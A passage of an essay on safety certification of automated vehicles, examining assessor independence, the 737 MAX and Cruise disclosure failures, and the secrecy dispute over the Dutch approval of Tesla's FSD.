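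Language models may help as extra readers. *LLMs as Judges* found them useful assistants that sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on. The best models in that study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, are now old, so its conclusion that language models can't yet replace human reviewers needs retesting.

Adler and Klaes still favour safety cases, and suggest looking for standard high-level claims that could serve as common criteria. In the meantime, a certifier can take a simpler approach by having two assessors work separately, compare their findings before either talks to the maker, and write down in advance what would make them refuse certification. For the shuttle, the ground for refusal was exceeding the limit of 1 in 1,000. Two assessors might disagree about how worrying an incomplete list is, but they would agree that 2.2 per cent exceeds that limit.

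### Ninety-three per cent ready

Some makers now publish the progress of their safety cases as a percentage. The driverless-truck company PlusAI (2025) reported that its "Safety Case Readiness" had risen from 75 to 86 per cent in half a year. PlusAI (2026) reported that it had reached 93.4 per cent by the first half of 2026, and the company aims for 100 per cent before it launches in 2027.

PlusAI defines the figure as progress towards completing the engineering evidence, which is reasonable for a manager to track. Publishing it every six months also gives outsiders a target to hold the company to. But a reader can easily mistake 93.4 per cent ready for 93.4 per cent safe. The announcement does not say how many items make up the total or how the company weights them, and the remaining 6.6 per cent could be the hardest part. In the same half-year, PlusAI released software that can drive at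 night and through roadworks. New abilities need new evidence, so an assessor would want to know whether the total also grew.

A percentage of this kind counts evidence whether or not it has withstood a challenge. The shuttle's safety case would have scored 100 per cent on the morning the assessor asked to see the recordings, because it had evidence for all five sub-claims.

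## Independence, trade secrets and public disclosure

The assessor who asked for the shuttle maker's recordings made the maker retrain its network and repeat its tests. If she had needed the maker's next contract, she might have accepted its list of pedestrians. Good evidence is of little use if the assessor has reasons not to examine it closely, and people who have to rely on her verdict may want to see some of that evidence themselves.

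### What makes an assessor independent

The second pair of eyes that DO-178C requires isn't enough for independent assurance, which depends on five conditions.

| Condition | How it fails | Safeguard for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Money: her income doesn't depend on the verdict | A test laboratory earns 40 per cent of its revenue from one maker | A fee fixed in advance and owed even after a refusal |
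| Staff: she has no personal stake in the product | She used to write the braking software, or hopes the maker will hire her | Declared interests, and a waiting period before she can join the maker |
| Reporting line: nobody above her needs the approval | Her manager also answers for the launch date | Findings that go straight to the certifier, and a record of any that a manager overrules |
| Choice of tests: she decides what to try | The maker proposes the list and she accepts it | Some tests that she chooses after reading the hazard analysis and doesn't announce |
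| Skill: she can tell a weak argument from a strong one | She doesn't know what to ask about a training set | A specialist in machine learning on the team |

A certifier's need for independence can conflict with its need for expertise. Many of the people who understand driving networks have worked for companies that build them, so a strict independence rule for staff may leave the certifier with nobody able to challenge the maker. A former employee also knows where the weak spots are likely to be. It seems better to let her take part, provided she declares the connection and someone else makes the final decision.

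An assessor can meet every condition and still approve a dangerous system if the maker doesn't tell her how it works.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

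The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. It followed written rules and had no learned component, so an engineer could have described its logic in a paragraph.

Boeing changed those rules in 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed.

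| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A steep angle to the air and a high g-force, as in a tight turn | A steep angle to the air alone |
| Speed range | High | High and low |
| Largest tail movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° at low speed |

The tail has less effect at low speed, so the larger angle was less drastic than it looks. But without the g-force condition, one faulty angle sensor was enough to set MCAS off in ordinary flight. The tail moved at 0.27° per second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to a false activation within about four seconds, by which time the tail would have moved about 1.1°. After ten seconds it would have moved the full 2.5°. If the pilot corrected the movement with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

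The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about this. The NTSB reported in 2019 that when Boeing simulated false activations, it left out the other alarms that a failed angle sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had therefore validated the pilots' response under much easier conditions than the crews faced.

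According to a 2020 timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents explaining the 2016 revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had similarly concluded in 2019 that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole function could do.

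The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. According to the inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The agency had few people to do the work itself, and about 45 staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

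The authorised employees acted for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also quotes minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification and training work. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, and an authorised employee agreed.

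In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. As a result, airline manuals and training materials in the US omitted MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two pilots who was charged.

MCAS would have been easy to explain to anyone who received an up-to-date description, although opacity is mostly blamed on learned components. A certifier can guard against outdated descriptions by making one person responsible for each function that can cause a crash, and by requiring the maker to tell that person whenever a change invalidates an earlier analysis. Congress took a similar approach in December 2020, when it required aircraft makers to disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

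### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

The dragging mattered most for certification, because few drivers could have avoided the first impact. Engineers Cruise later hired found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its software responded to side impacts by pulling over. The same error could have occurred in any car in the fleet.

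Cruise met California regulators the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the full video. A law firm that investigated for Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that a poor internet connection had disrupted it in some meetings, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licensed the passenger service, did not receive the full video until about two weeks later.

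The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise more than the fines, which were trivial for a company of its size. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

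Even by Cruise's own account, the regulators had to notice the most important fact themselves. The shuttle's certifier should therefore require every crash report to come with a written timeline that runs until someone switches the vehicle off, and with the complete recording, so that it can check the timeline.

### Tesla and the Dutch authority

In the dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the regulator has seen much more than the public has. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver remains responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over.

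RDW approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026, under an article of EU law that allows exemptions for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of evidence for the exemption, argues that a neural network trained to imitate good human driving is incompatible with deterministic, rule-based regulation. One exemption lets the system exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

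According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. RDW staff checked how Tesla had collected its European data and reviewed the statistics. Tesla must now report monthly instead of annually. RDW says nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

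Outsiders can't interpret that last figure well, because the explanation doesn't define "relevant". Even if it means that nobody died, the mileage formula used earlier for driverless fleets gives only an upper limit of about 20 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the US average. RDW's description of the result also changed, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its first statement to "at least as safe" in the later one. The difference may be only a matter of translation, but outsiders can't check either description against the results.

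Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW would not explain how it measured safety or why it found the system safe, saying that this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In April 2025 it asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release one document, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026). RDW says it decided on its own to withhold the material. Experts in European vehicle law told Kirkham and Mannes that the authority was withholding far too much under the guise of trade secrets.

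The experts make a strong case for disclosing the test methods. RDW ran its tests with its own equipment, and a description of where a dummy pedestrian stood, or what counted as a failure, would reveal little about Tesla's software. Some detailed results, such as the exact distance at which the cameras stop detecting a motorcycle at night, might reveal more.

Secrecy also makes it hard for RDW to answer doubts about its independence. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails, found that Tesla repeatedly tried to reduce the intensity of the review and had some success in setting the terms and methods of testing. Five experts who read the exchanges were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and doesn't compromise its assessment. Tesla's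 influence over the tests is a more serious concern than the friendly tone of some emails, which is weak evidence of bias because any assessor has to work with the maker for months. If RDW published the list of tests and marked the ones Tesla had proposed, outsiders could judge whether that influence had done any harm.

| Material | The public | Other national authorities | RDW |
|---|---|---|---|
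| RDW's tests | The number of runs and the general conditions | Information that RDW shares in confidence | All methods and results |
| Tesla's statistics | Tesla's dashboard and its published limits | The studies that Tesla sent them | The European data and how Tesla collected and analysed them |
| Reasons for approval | The conclusion | Whatever RDW explains to them | The full reasoning |
| The network and its training data | A general description | Not stated | Not stated; its public account covers only driving tests and data analysis |

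The other authorities can at least ask questions about the Dutch approval. In June, Finland's Traficom (2026) was still examining it and had discussed it with both Tesla and RDW. But according to Carscoops, authorities in six other European countries, including Germany and Denmark, also refuse to release the information they hold.

Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the permitted excess from 50 per cent to 10, which lowered the ceiling in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). That removes most of the problem but doesn't strictly meet Sweden's condition. This objection led to a change perhaps partly because anyone in the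 car could see the speeding on the speedometer.

The public has had less information about another reported weakness. In June, newmobility.news reported that Dutch testing had found the system unreliable at detecting motorcyclists. RDW's public explanation doesn't mention motorcyclists, so a rider can't tell from it whether Tesla fixed the fault before approval, whether RDW considered the driver's supervision sufficient, or whether the report was wrong.

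As of early December 2026, the system had no EU-wide approval, though several countries had recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states, or 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population (ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). Italy's support in November brought the number of supporting states to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Germany's transport minister favours fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), and Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population. The committee could vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December (ETSC's *Q&A*, 2026).

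### The case for confidentiality

Makers would probably tell a certifier less if their rivals could read what they disclosed. This matters most for material that no rule requires them to provide, such as records of near misses or abandoned designs, and less for evidence they must supply to get approval.

Code and training data also have commercial value because competitors don't have them. Tesla made a broader claim in a US lawsuit over crash data. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* reports that Tesla argued competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software. Competitors could do that, but so could buyers and pedestrians. If that justified secrecy, a manufacturer could withhold any meaningful safety result.

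Security is a better reason for keeping some items private. Someone who has a network's weights can calculate which small changes to a road sign would make the network misread it. A table of stopping distances is much less useful to an attacker. Certifiers also have good reason to hide the details of future tests, but only until the tests are over.

### The case for publication

Outsiders find errors in safety data, as they did in the US figures that Tesla sent to European regulators. According to Carscoops, the figures compared Tesla crashes severe enough to set off an airbag with a national rate that included milder crashes. If one crash in three sets off an airbag, this comparison would make a car of average safety look three times as safe as average. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that independent researchers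 called the figures misleading marketing. The Dutch regulator, RDW, denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)) and said its own assessment didn't rest on those statistics.

Tesla's dashboard has since shown that even partial publication can be useful. It reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. It also states that the fleet-wide comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic density. If drivers switch the system off in heavy rain, manual driving will look worse than it is. The dashboard also reports a 98.9 per cent pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests in European cities, so an assessor can ask about the 77 or so failures.

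Much of the collision evidence comes from North America. RDW has stressed that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so US problems don't necessarily apply in Europe. But this also makes the American safety figures weaker evidence for the European version. Readers can notice this only because both the figures and RDW's statement are public.

Claims Journal reports that regulators in other countries are also depending heavily on the Dutch work to decide their votes, so a flaw in RDW's method could spread across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) states that once the EU authorises this kind of exemption, the European Commission must immediately take steps to adapt the general rules. A closed committee's vote on one product would therefore shape the rules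 for all manufacturers.

The council sent RDW nine questions, including whether RDW tested the system at night, how it assessed drivers' tendency to rely too much on the system over weeks of use, and how the system recognises that a driver is holding a phone. RDW could answer at least the first two without revealing any of Tesla's code.

### Between secrecy and full disclosure

The shuttle's safety case gives a way to compare the options. The shuttle's maker had tested the network against an incomplete list of pedestrians and the back-up scanner only with a standing dummy.

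| Option | Who can check what | What stays secret | Would it expose the shuttle's faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary of the safety case | Anyone can check the claims, assumptions and main figures | Code, data and detailed design | The list, only if the summary explains how the maker compiled it |
| Supervised inspection at the maker's offices | Approved experts can examine code and recordings but take nothing away | Everything except their conclusions | Both, if they can count the people in the video themselves |
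| Peer review by other authorities | Specialists can check the whole file and vote against approval | Everything, unless they publish their opinion | Both, if they repeat some of the work |
| Test methods and results only | Anyone can judge the tests and repeat some of them | Code, data and the argument | The dummy, but probably not the list |

A published summary takes little effort to produce and reaches the most people, but the maker or the certifier chooses what goes in it. It should include the assumptions, which rarely need to be secret. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. It works only if their clothes let enough heat through, so the factory has to know this to use the machine safely. The hospital needs to know if the shuttle's scanner can't detect someone sitting beside a parked car.

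Of the arrangements that let people examine a system's internals, supervised inspection protects trade secrets best. But if the maker picks the experts and can veto their report, the public learns little more than what the maker wants it to hear. The certifier should choose the experts, and the confidentiality agreement should let them publish whether they found a serious fault, even if they can't describe the code behind it.

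Peer review suits the EU because the other authorities already have a vote. There is a precedent in aviation, where Europe's agency did its own review and flight tests after the 737 MAX crashes instead of simply accepting the FAA's decision that the aircraft could return to service. Having 26 authorities repeat all of RDW's work would be wasteful, but two could each rerun a sample of the tests and publish a short opinion, including any disagreement.

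If a maker publishes only its methods and results, researchers can spot missing conditions but can't see why the maker thinks the results are enough. Adler and Klaes make a similar point about audits against traditional standards, where an auditor can check every required document while the argument that the documents together show the system is safe remains implicit.

*Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, suggests that makers publish only non-confidential test data, or that regulators run their own trials before deployment so that makers needn't disclose secrets. RDW ran its own trials, but the Dutch dispute suggests that such trials reassure few critics unless the regulator also publishes its methods.

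For the shuttle, combining the options would work better than choosing one. The certifier could publish the safety case summary and the methods and results of completed tests, give other authorities the full file in confidence, and leave code and recordings at the maker's offices. The maker would have to mark each passage it wants withheld and give a reason, and the certifier would decide. The published version should list the subject of every withheld passage, so that readers can at least see that a section on motorcyclists exists. The certifier and the maker should agree on these terms before the maker applies, because a certifier that promises secrecy first will find it hard to publish anything later.
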